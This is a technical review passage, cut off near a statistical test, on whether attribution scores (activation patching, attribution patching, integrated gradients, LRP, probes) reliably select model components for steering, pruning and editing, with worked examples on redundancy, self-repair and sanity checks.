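# Does attribution faithfulness matter when attributions are used to control a model?

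## Attribution scores and their use for choosing what to change

Attribution methods give each part of a neural network a score that estimates how much it contributes to a chosen output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort these methods by whether they score input features, training examples, or components inside the network. Most of the methods began as tools for explanation. For instance, a doctor might want to see which pixels led an image classifier to its diagnosis.

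Scores for internal components have since also been used to choose which parts of a model to change. Someone who wants a language model to stop producing toxic text, or to lose a memorized fact, can use an attribution method to rank the parts to change. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues survey more than 200 papers on locating parts of a model and then acting on them. However, explaining a model is a different task from choosing what to change in it. A score that misdescribes the model might still lead to a good place to intervene, and an intervention might work for reasons unrelated to the score used to choose it.

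### The parts that receive the scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on. The running sum at a given token position is the residual stream. If $x^l$ is its value before layer $l$, then, leaving out some normalization steps,

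$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \sum_h a^{l,h} + m^l,$$

where $a^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer and $m^l$ is the output of the layer's MLP. After the last layer the model compares the final sum with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a logit for every candidate next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron's activation depends on what is in the stream, and the neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation.

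Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to interpret or edit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns a much larger set of directions and rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

The directions $v_i$ are the SAE features, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of each feature on input $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the features don't capture. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and the error still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

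Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make language models answer more truthfully by changing a small number of attention heads. One such model, LLaMA-7B, has seven billion parameters and 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The version of the method that Wang and Veitch (2025) later re-examined in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* changed 16 of them. There are about $6 \times 10^{34}$ ways to pick 16 heads out of 1,024, too many to try, so the method needs a selector, which is any rule for ranking the heads.

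### Scores that come from an intervention

The most direct way to score a part is to change it and see what happens. Let $m(x)$ be a number that summarizes the behavior on input $x$, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and let $z$ be the activation of the part. Ablation sets $z$ to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and records

$$m(x \mid z \leftarrow 0) - m(x).$$

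A large drop means that the output depended on the part. But the part may never be zero in ordinary use, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar internal state rather than the loss of the part's contribution.

Activation patching replaces $z$ with a value that does occur. It needs two inputs, an original and a contrasting one, and it copies the part's activation from the contrasting run into the original run:

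$$E(z) = m(x_{\text{orig}} \mid z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}}) - m(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

For example, Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and define $m$ as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If copying one neuron's activation from the plural run into the singular run raises $m$ by a lot, that neuron strongly influences the choice of verb on this pair.

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), restores information instead of disturbing it. It takes three runs. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer. In the last run the noise stays, but one internal state $h$ gets its clean value back. The score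 is the recovered probability of the correct answer $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o],$$

where the star marks the corrupted input. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cost 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them.

All of these scores need a separate run of the model for each part, so scoring every part of a large model takes many runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count $2.7 \times 10^9$ neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

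### Gradient estimates of the same effect

Attribution patching replaces the many runs with one calculation. The gradient $\nabla_z m$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes as $z$ moves slightly. Multiplying it by the full distance that patching would move $z$ gives a straight-line estimate of the effect:

$$\hat{E}(z) = \nabla_z m\big|_{z_{\text{orig}}} \cdot (z_{\text{contrast}} - z_{\text{orig}}).$$

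Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every part of the model at once. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all the parts by this estimate, then patching the top candidates to measure their actual effects.

The order of the subtraction in the estimate matters. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate to choose attention heads for steering, with $m$ as the log-probability of a whole contrasting response minus that of the original one. The paper prints the subtraction in reverse, as $z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{contrast}}$. Following the printed formula and keeping the highest scores would select the heads whose patching most lowers the odds of the wanted response. The order does not affect a ranking by absolute value.

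If there is no contrasting input, $z_{\text{contrast}}$ can be set to zero. The estimate is then $-\nabla_z m \cdot z$, the predicted change in $m$ when the part is ablated. The negative of this estimate is gradient times activation, the part's predicted contribution to $m$.

The gradient estimate treats the function as a straight line, so it can be wrong when the function bends. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient estimate gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

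Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the correct value. The scores of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Marks and colleagues apply the idea inside a model by averaging the gradient at ten points between $z_{\text{contrast}}$ and $z_{\text{orig}}$. If only that part of the model changes along the path, the resulting score approaches the exact patching effect as the number of points grows. The averaging requires more passes through the model.

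Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands its value back layer by layer. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes it, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. In outline,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is an input's activation and $w_{ij}$ its weight. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the share that constant terms absorb. Transformers complicate this, because attention weights and normalization factors themselves depend on the input. Common versions of LRP treat both as constants. For a plain linear layer the simplest rule reduces to gradient times input, as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues note in *RelP* (2025).

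Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients and compared both versions with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model must identify who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient estimate had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while the LRP version reached 0.956. Marks and colleagues, however, found the ordinary estimate accurate for SAE features outside the earliest layers. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors were concentrated in a few components, with four accounting for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example.

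### Direct contributions and probes

Because the residual stream is a sum, the final logits split into pieces as well. Direct logit attribution computes the piece that each part wrote. In the form that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses, the gap between two answers $y$ and $y'$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \frac{w \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_h \frac{w \cdot a_h}{\rho} + \sum_l \frac{w \cdot m_l}{\rho},$$

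where $e$ is the token's initial vector, $a_h$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs, $w$ is the direction that separates the two answers, and $\rho$ is the scale factor of the final normalization. The equation is exact for a given prompt. It still differs from ablation, since removing a part changes $\rho$ and everything that later parts would have computed from its output. It also credits the last part that wrote the answer into the stream and gives nothing to an earlier head that supplied the information. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) carries the split one step further, to the contribution of each source token through each head.

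Another method uses linear probes. A probe is a small classifier, $p(z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot z)$, that learns to predict a label from a part's activation. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each head on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, labeled by whether the answer was true, and ranked the heads by accuracy on held-out pairs. The best head reached 83.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. High accuracy means that a linear classifier can read information about truth from the head's output. A probe cannot show whether later layers use that information, so its accuracy can be used to select heads but does not estimate their causal contribution.

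### From a ranking to a changed model

The usual procedure is short. Score every part, sort the scores, keep the top $k$ (or the bottom $k$), and change those parts.

Steering changes activations while the model runs. For the heads they selected, Li and colleagues replaced each head's output $z_h$ with

$$z_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h,$$

and left the other heads alone. Here $\theta_h$ is a direction associated with true answers, for instance the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, $\sigma_h$ is the spread of activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They had no theory for the best $k$ or $\alpha$ and found both by search. The gain thus reflects the choice of heads, the direction and the strength together, and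 the headline number cannot separate them.

An intervention can also remove features from a model. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier trained to predict a person's profession from a text, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. They used attribution to narrow the model's features to a short list, and a person marked those that looked irrelevant to profession. Ablating the marked features raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's output had matched gender 87.4% of the time, and this fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

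Editing changes the weights, so the effect lasts. In ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, causal tracing points to the MLPs in the middle layers, and the editor treats one weight matrix $W$ there as a lookup table. One vector, $k_*$, stands for the subject (the Space Needle). An optimization finds another, $v_*$, that makes the model give the new answer (Paris). The update

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^\top$$

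then makes $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. $C$ summarizes the keys that are typical of ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the gap between the new value and the old. Unlearning is a change of the same kind with a negative aim: the model should lose certain knowledge and keep the rest.

Pruning removes the parts of a model with the lowest attribution scores. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) describes a typical method, which ranks the neurons within each layer by attribution and deletes the same fraction of low scorers from every layer, without retraining. Similar work on attention heads dates back to at least 2019, when *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used LRP to score heads in a study of which ones a translation model can do without. Wrongly low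 scores do the most harm in pruning, because they can cause useful parts to be deleted. Steering the top 16 heads can still succeed if a good head is overlooked, as long as the chosen ones work.

### What "the attribution was correct" can mean

A correct explanation is usually called "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people, and warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection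 to how the model reached its answer. They also argue for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, since any simplified account of a large model will be wrong somewhere.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a "reasoning process", so it is too vague to test on a ranking of 1,024 heads. Saying that an attribution picked the right 16 heads can mean any of three different things.

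The effect claim is that the score matches the result of a specified intervention. The specification names the part of the model, the value that replaces its activation, the inputs and the metric. Anyone can then check the claim by running the intervention. Attribution patching is accurate to the extent that its scores match the results of such interventions.

The localization claim is that the unmodified model computes or stores the behavior in those parts. No single intervention settles this claim. Meng and colleagues, for example, proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token.

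The control claim is that changing those parts changes the behavior as desired. Whether it does depends on how the parts are changed as well as which ones, because one steering vector may do nothing useful at a head where another works well. The claim also varies in strength. Changing the 16 heads may be sufficient for more truthful answers. The result is specific if changing 16 comparable heads, picked at random, does not have the same effect. The heads are necessary if no change elsewhere would work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that when a study edits a model where its analysis suggested, success alone does not show that the place was necessary or the best available, or that stronger scores lead to better edits.

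A small example shows that one of these claims can hold when others fail. Suppose that two heads both write the correct answer with strength 1, and that the output is the larger of the two values. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so each has an exact ablation score of zero, and the effect claim holds. But the model does compute the answer in those heads, and pruning both because of their zero scores would remove it. Raising either one to 2 would double the output, so both are also good places to steer. Real models have this kind of redundancy, in which several parts can each support the same behavior. For the same reason, Zhang, Zheng and Wang caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful account of what a set of them does together.

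The control claim can also be true when the localization claim is false. A steering vector may push a head's output into a range it never reaches without steering, and later layers may respond even though the head played no part in the original behavior. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of which layer held the fact before. Wang and Veitch, who use "localization" to mean what this report calls the control claim, found a case in which optimized edits to random heads often worked as well as edits to the 16 heads selected with probes.

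### Two questions, and who needs the answers

Separating the effect, localization and control claims leaves two questions. The first is whether the known failures of attribution methods, which are failures of the effect or localization claim, also lead to poor choices of what to change. The second is whether a successful change, which supports the control claim, gives any reason to believe the effect and localization claims.

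For some purposes only the control claim matters. A company that wants a smaller model can prune by any score that works and measure the loss in accuracy directly. People who edit models for safety or privacy often need more, because they cannot test every situation in which the edit has to hold. For example, an edit may stop a model from revealing a memorized home address in response to any prompt on a test list. If the edit left the weights that store the address intact, a different prompt or a little further training could bring it back. Anyone who promises that the address is gone is therefore making the localization claim, that the edit changed the weights that store it, even if the tests measured only the model's responses.

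Monitoring a model through the heads used to steer it raises a similar difficulty. Even if steering 16 heads makes a model refuse dangerous requests, Wang and Veitch caution against watching those heads for signs of trouble, because changes at unrelated locations can alter the same behavior without affecting them. Locating components and then intervening on them is already widespread. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* covers work that locates neurons, heads or SAE features for toxicity, hallucination and refusal and then suppresses, amplifies or retrains them. Zhang and colleagues concede in the survey that the field has no standard way to evaluate localization methods, and that interventions often rely on a single method without a formal guarantee.

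## When an inaccurate score still picks a good target

An explanation depends on the values of the scores. If an attribution method gives one head 0.8 and another 0.4, a reader will conclude that the first head mattered twice as much. Choosing which heads to change requires less accuracy, because it depends only on which heads are in the top (or bottom) group. Scores can therefore be badly wrong and still lead to the best available choice, within limits that can be derived with simple algebra.

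### How much error a selection tolerates

Let $v_i$ be the gain from applying the planned change to part $i$ alone, and suppose that gains add up, so that changing a set $S$ yields $V(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i$. Suppose also that every score $s_i$ lies within $e$ of $v_i$. Let $S^*$ be the best possible set of $k$ parts and $\hat{S}$ the $k$ parts with the highest scores. Then

$$V(\hat{S}) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in \hat{S}} s_i - ke \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in S^*} s_i - ke \;\ge\; V(S^*) - 2ke.$$

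The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no other set of $k$ parts has a higher total score than $\hat{S}$. The selection therefore loses at most $2ke$ compared with the best set. Parts in both sets cancel, so the bound tightens to $2e$ for each wrong pick. If the gap between the $k$-th largest true effect and the next one exceeds $2e$, there are no wrong picks.

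For example, four parts of a model might have true effects of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, but scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first score is 0.3 too low, the third is three times the true effect, and the top two are in the wrong order. But the two parts with the highest scores are still the two with the largest true effects.

An error in the scores, however large, does no harm if it preserves the order that the selector uses. If $s_i = g(v_i)$ for a strictly increasing function $g$, the scores rank the parts in the same order as the true effects. A method that shrinks every effect to a hundredth of its size, or compresses the large effects, picks the same parts as a perfect method. Adding 0.5 to every score doesn't change a ranking by signed value, but it turns effects of −0.6 and 0.2 into −0.1 and 0.7, which reverses their ranking by absolute value.

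Research on deciding whom to treat draws the same distinction. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) distinguishes between estimating each person's effect, ranking people by effect, and classifying their effects as above or below a threshold. If the rule is to treat everyone whose effect exceeds 1%, overestimating the effect on someone whose true effect is above 1% does not change the decision. According to *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), making good treatment decisions does not require accurate effect estimates, but evaluating those decisions afterwards does.

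Rushing and Nanda (2024) make a similar argument in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* about finding the components that matter for a task. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional error seldom moves one of them out of the important group. Borderline components can still be misclassified if the error differs from one component to the next.

All of this assumes that the effects are additive and that the scores estimate the effect of the planned change. Both assumptions are often false for language models.

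### Redundant parts

Suppose that two parts feed an output with a ceiling:

$$y = \min(1,\, a + b), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either part leaves $y$ unchanged and both gradients are zero. Setting one part to zero leaves $y$ at 1, so single ablation also gives each part a score of zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each part 0.5. Removing both parts lowers $y$ from 1 to 0.

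With a third part to choose from, ablation and integrated gradients lead to different deletions. Let $y = \min(1, a + b) + 0.1c$ with $c = 1$. Single ablation now scores $a$ and $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 0.1. Pruning the two lowest-scoring parts therefore deletes $a$ and $b$, and $y$ falls from 1.1 to 0.1. Integrated gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which leads to deleting $c$ and one of the pair, and $y$ falls only to 1. Ablation is better for pruning a single part, because it leads to deleting $a$ or $b$, which leaves $y$ unchanged, while integrated gradients leads to deleting $c$, which lowers $y$ by 0.1. The same scores can thus select good or bad targets, depending on how many parts are pruned.

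The Shapley value, another option, averages what a part adds to every possible subset of the others. It also gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each. Zhang and colleagues note in their comparison of attribution types that this averaging captures interactions that single perturbations miss, but takes a lot of compute because there are so many subsets.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this kind of redundancy an OR gate. They show that removing parts from a normal run cannot recover all the inputs of an OR gate, and that gradient estimates of the effect of removal find none of them. Restoring parts in a corrupted run does find them, because either input alone can switch the output back on. But restoring parts fails on AND gates, which need several inputs together.

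In general, the effect of patching a set of parts equals the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*). In the capped example, this sum is $1 = 0 + 0 + 1$, so the interaction term accounts for the whole effect. A set of 16 heads has 65,519 interaction terms, and a list of the heads' 16 individual scores includes none of these terms.

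Their measurements on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, show how large the interactions can get. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Ablating the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.07 when the circuit had already been ablated.

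Interactions vanish if everything downstream responds linearly, and they tend to grow as patching changes a part's activation by a larger amount. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from programs. Researchers use such models to test attribution methods, but good results on them may be weak evidence of how the methods perform on trained models.

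### Self-repair

In the capped example, both parts are active all along. Language models also contain parts that contribute more when another part is missing, a behavior known as self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. In many cases, a later attention layer then favored the original answer more strongly. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

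Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found that the amount of self-repair varied widely between heads, and even between tokens for the same head. This variation can change the order of parts ranked by single ablation, whereas self-repair that always restored 70% of a part's effect would preserve it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved without the head. Part of the repair came from normalization, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream and the final rescaling then amplifies what remains.

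In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output in the names task. The logit gap fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model cannot always reveal a backup. They construct a backup and an irrelevant part with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Any score computed from these quantities must be the same for both, even though the backup matters once the primary parts are removed.

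To fix this, they measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by the increase. On the names task, this ranking places a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The method requires someone to specify the primary heads, and it is less convincing elsewhere. Its scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

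Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts do nothing new when another part is removed. They asked four models whether statements were true and found, in each, one or two core neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations step by step from their normal values towards their values for the opposite verdict, and tracked 81 downstream units. For 52 of these units, support for the correct verdict rose roughly linearly as the core signal weakened. These units had been opposing the core neurons all along, and their opposition shrank with the signal. When the core activations were moved far enough, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. An accurate score from the intact model would mark this neuron as harmful, which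 would mislead someone who also plans to remove the core neurons. The evidence comes from this one true-or-false task and the names task in GPT-2 small.

### Inactive parts

Redundancy breaks the assumption that effects add up. A score can also fail as a selector when they add up perfectly:

$$y = a + 10c, \qquad a = 1,\; c = 0.$$

The output is 1, and all of it comes from $a$. Ablation, gradient times activation and integrated gradients from zero correctly give $a$ a score of 1 and $c$ a score of 0. But raising $a$ by 1 gives $y = 2$, while raising $c$ by 1 gives $y = 11$, so these scores rank the two parts in the wrong order for steering. The plain gradient is 1 for $a$ and 10 for $c$, which ranks them correctly for steering even though it is a poor account of where the current output came from. Depending on the intervention, an unfaithful attribution can therefore select a better target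 than a faithful one.

The bound still holds here, but it is too loose to be useful. The score of $c$ misestimates the steering effect by 10, so the bound allows a loss of 20, while the actual loss is 9. Most SAE features are, like $c$, inactive on any given input. A contrasting input can solve the problem. If $c$ equals 1 in the contrasting run, attribution patching multiplies the gradient of 10 by a difference of 1 and ranks $c$ first.

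Exact measurements on a real model can disagree in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 small twice on the names task. To measure the loss from removing a head's contribution, they copied its activation from a corrupted run into the normal run. To measure the gain from inserting that contribution, they copied the normal activation into the corrupted run. One of the name-copying heads ranked first by insertion, with a score of 2.58, but twelfth by removal, with 0.29. Removing heads that help detect the repeated name did clear damage, but inserting any one of them alone did almost nothing, because their output is useful only when other heads are active. In GPT-2 medium, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.15. Pruning resembles removal, while steering resembles insertion because it adds a signal to a run that lacks it, so a score measured in one direction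 may be a poor guide to the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a related result about input features. It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that satisfy completeness and treat non-interacting features separately. For sufficiently rich classes of models, the scores from these methods are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at algorithmic recourse, the task of working out which inputs to change to get a different decision. A method can therefore satisfy completeness without its scores being a reliable guide to changing the output.

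### What pruning, steering and editing require

Pruning depends on the bottom of the ranking and on the joint effects of the deleted parts. The true effects at the bottom are small and similar, so small errors can reorder them. Pruning also often deletes many parts, so these errors can add up. If it deletes 10,000 neurons whose scores are each off by at most 0.001, the bound allows a total loss of 20, not counting interactions.

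Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort short sequences of numbers and tested them on longer ones. Ye scored each head and MLP by the size of the gradient on its weights. These scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.27 with the effects of ablating each component alone. Components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation effect seemed safe to delete, since removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, and in one model accuracy fell from 73% to zero. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average of the single losses instead of their sum.

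The same experiment shows that an inaccurate score can be the better guide. On a sorting task, Ye removed the two parts whose gradient rank most exceeded their rank by single ablation, and accuracy fell by 25.4 points on average. A ranking by single ablation would favor deleting these parts. Removing the two with the opposite mismatch lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, so the gradient ranking was better at identifying the more important pair, although the losses varied widely between models. On a second task, reversing a sequence, the corresponding losses were 10.1 and 36.4 points, so single ablation was the better guide there.

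Recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids the simplest version of the problem. In the capped example, once $a$ is gone, ablating $b$ causes the full drop of 1. The problem also matters for safety, because the weights behind a model's refusals are redundant.

Steering needs the right sign and a good response to a large push. The same bound covers errors in sign. Suppose someone ranks parts by the absolute value of their scores and pushes each in the direction its score indicates. If pushing the other way reverses the effect, the loss is still at most $2ke$, since a score can have the wrong sign only if the true effect is no larger than $e$.

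The size of the push is harder to deal with. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and an ablation score measures the effect of a change whose size nobody chose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, so each value is 1 away from the midpoint of 4. Setting the neuron to zero moves it 4 below the midpoint. This reverses the signal on the true statement at four times its normal strength and amplifies the signal on the false statement fourfold. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear between the two natural values but flattened out beyond full reversal, so a score from inside that range may overestimate the effect of stronger steering. Some models, including Phi-4, also respond weakly to steering in general.

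*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added steering vectors to Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some features that promote the answer "No" were most active without steering and weakened when the vector was pushed in either direction. A slope measured at one steering strength cannot describe a response that changes direction like this. The study also ranked features by their direct contribution to "Yes" over "No". Restoring the unsteered activations of the 200 features that most favored "No" cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same for the 200 that most favored "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so the score picked useful targets only at the "No" end of the ranking.

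Editing needs a place where a new answer can be written without disturbing others. In ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, the formula for the new weights shows what this involves. The edit shifts the output for the chosen subject, whose key is $k_*$, from $Wk_*$ to $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the same edit shifts the output by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = r\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad r = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

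If another Seattle landmark has $r = 0.5$, half of the change meant for the Space Needle also reaches that landmark's output at this layer. If $r$ is close to zero, the edit barely changes that output. Causal tracing does not use $r$ to calculate its scores, so a layer with a lower score may be the better place to edit if its keys overlap less.

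## Which known failures of attribution methods carry over to selection

Most of the well-known criticism of attribution methods predates their use as selectors and concerns whether heatmaps over an image's pixels correctly show what a classifier responded to. Some of the faults would ruin a selector too. Others matter less for selection, because the planned change to the model settles a choice that an explanation leaves open.

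### Scores that barely depend on the weights

A saliency map is a heatmap of attribution scores over an image, and researchers used to judge these maps largely by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this can be misleading. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map after each step. If a map reflects what the model learned, it should change as the weights are randomized. In a second test, they trained a classifier on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a classifier trained on the true labels.

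The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed the first because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

A selector with this fault would rank the parts of a trained model almost as it ranks those of an untrained one. It could not find the heads where the model learned to refuse dangerous requests, or the weights that store a memorized address. Its ranking might still reflect the architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if steering worked best in the middle layers, a score that always favored those layers would beat a uniformly random choice. A layer-matched random control, which picks the same number of parts from each layer as the selector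 did, removes this advantage.

When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of their integrated gradients or gradient-times-input scores, the ranking stayed similar even after they had randomized several layers. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and only the gradient depends on the weights. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero in any network.

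That similarity is partly correct, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing in any network, trained or not. The same can happen with internal components. Suppose that activations range from 0.1 to 10 in size and gradients only from 0.5 to 2. The product of the two is then at least 5 in size for a part with an activation of 10, and at most 0.2 for a part with an activation of 0.1, whatever the later weights are. A pruning method that ranks parts by the size of this product could give almost the same ranking after randomization and still be right about which parts contribute little. For steering, the sign also matters, since pushing in the wrong direction does harm, and the signs did depend on the weights.

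Later work disputed the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task and the data. The researchers built images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. The maps from both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for the label and looked different from the maps of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomization, but that the outcome depends on how the random weights are drawn.

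Passing the test is weak evidence in any case, because a useless score can pass it. A score that ranked heads by the last digit of one of their weights, for example, would change completely under randomization. A version better suited to selectors would run the selector on a randomized copy of the model, then steer the trained model at the parts it picked. If those parts worked as well as the ones picked from the trained model, the selector's success would come from the architecture and the inputs.

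### Probes and features in untrained networks

Researchers have compared probes on trained and randomized networks since at least 2018, and SAE features since 2023. Several more tests of this kind followed in 2025 and 2026. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper proposes a simple statistical test. Let $T$ be the result of an analysis on the trained model, such as the accuracy of a probe, and let $T_b$ be the result of the same analysis on the $b$-th of $B$ randomized copies. Then

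$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value of $p$ is about 0.01.

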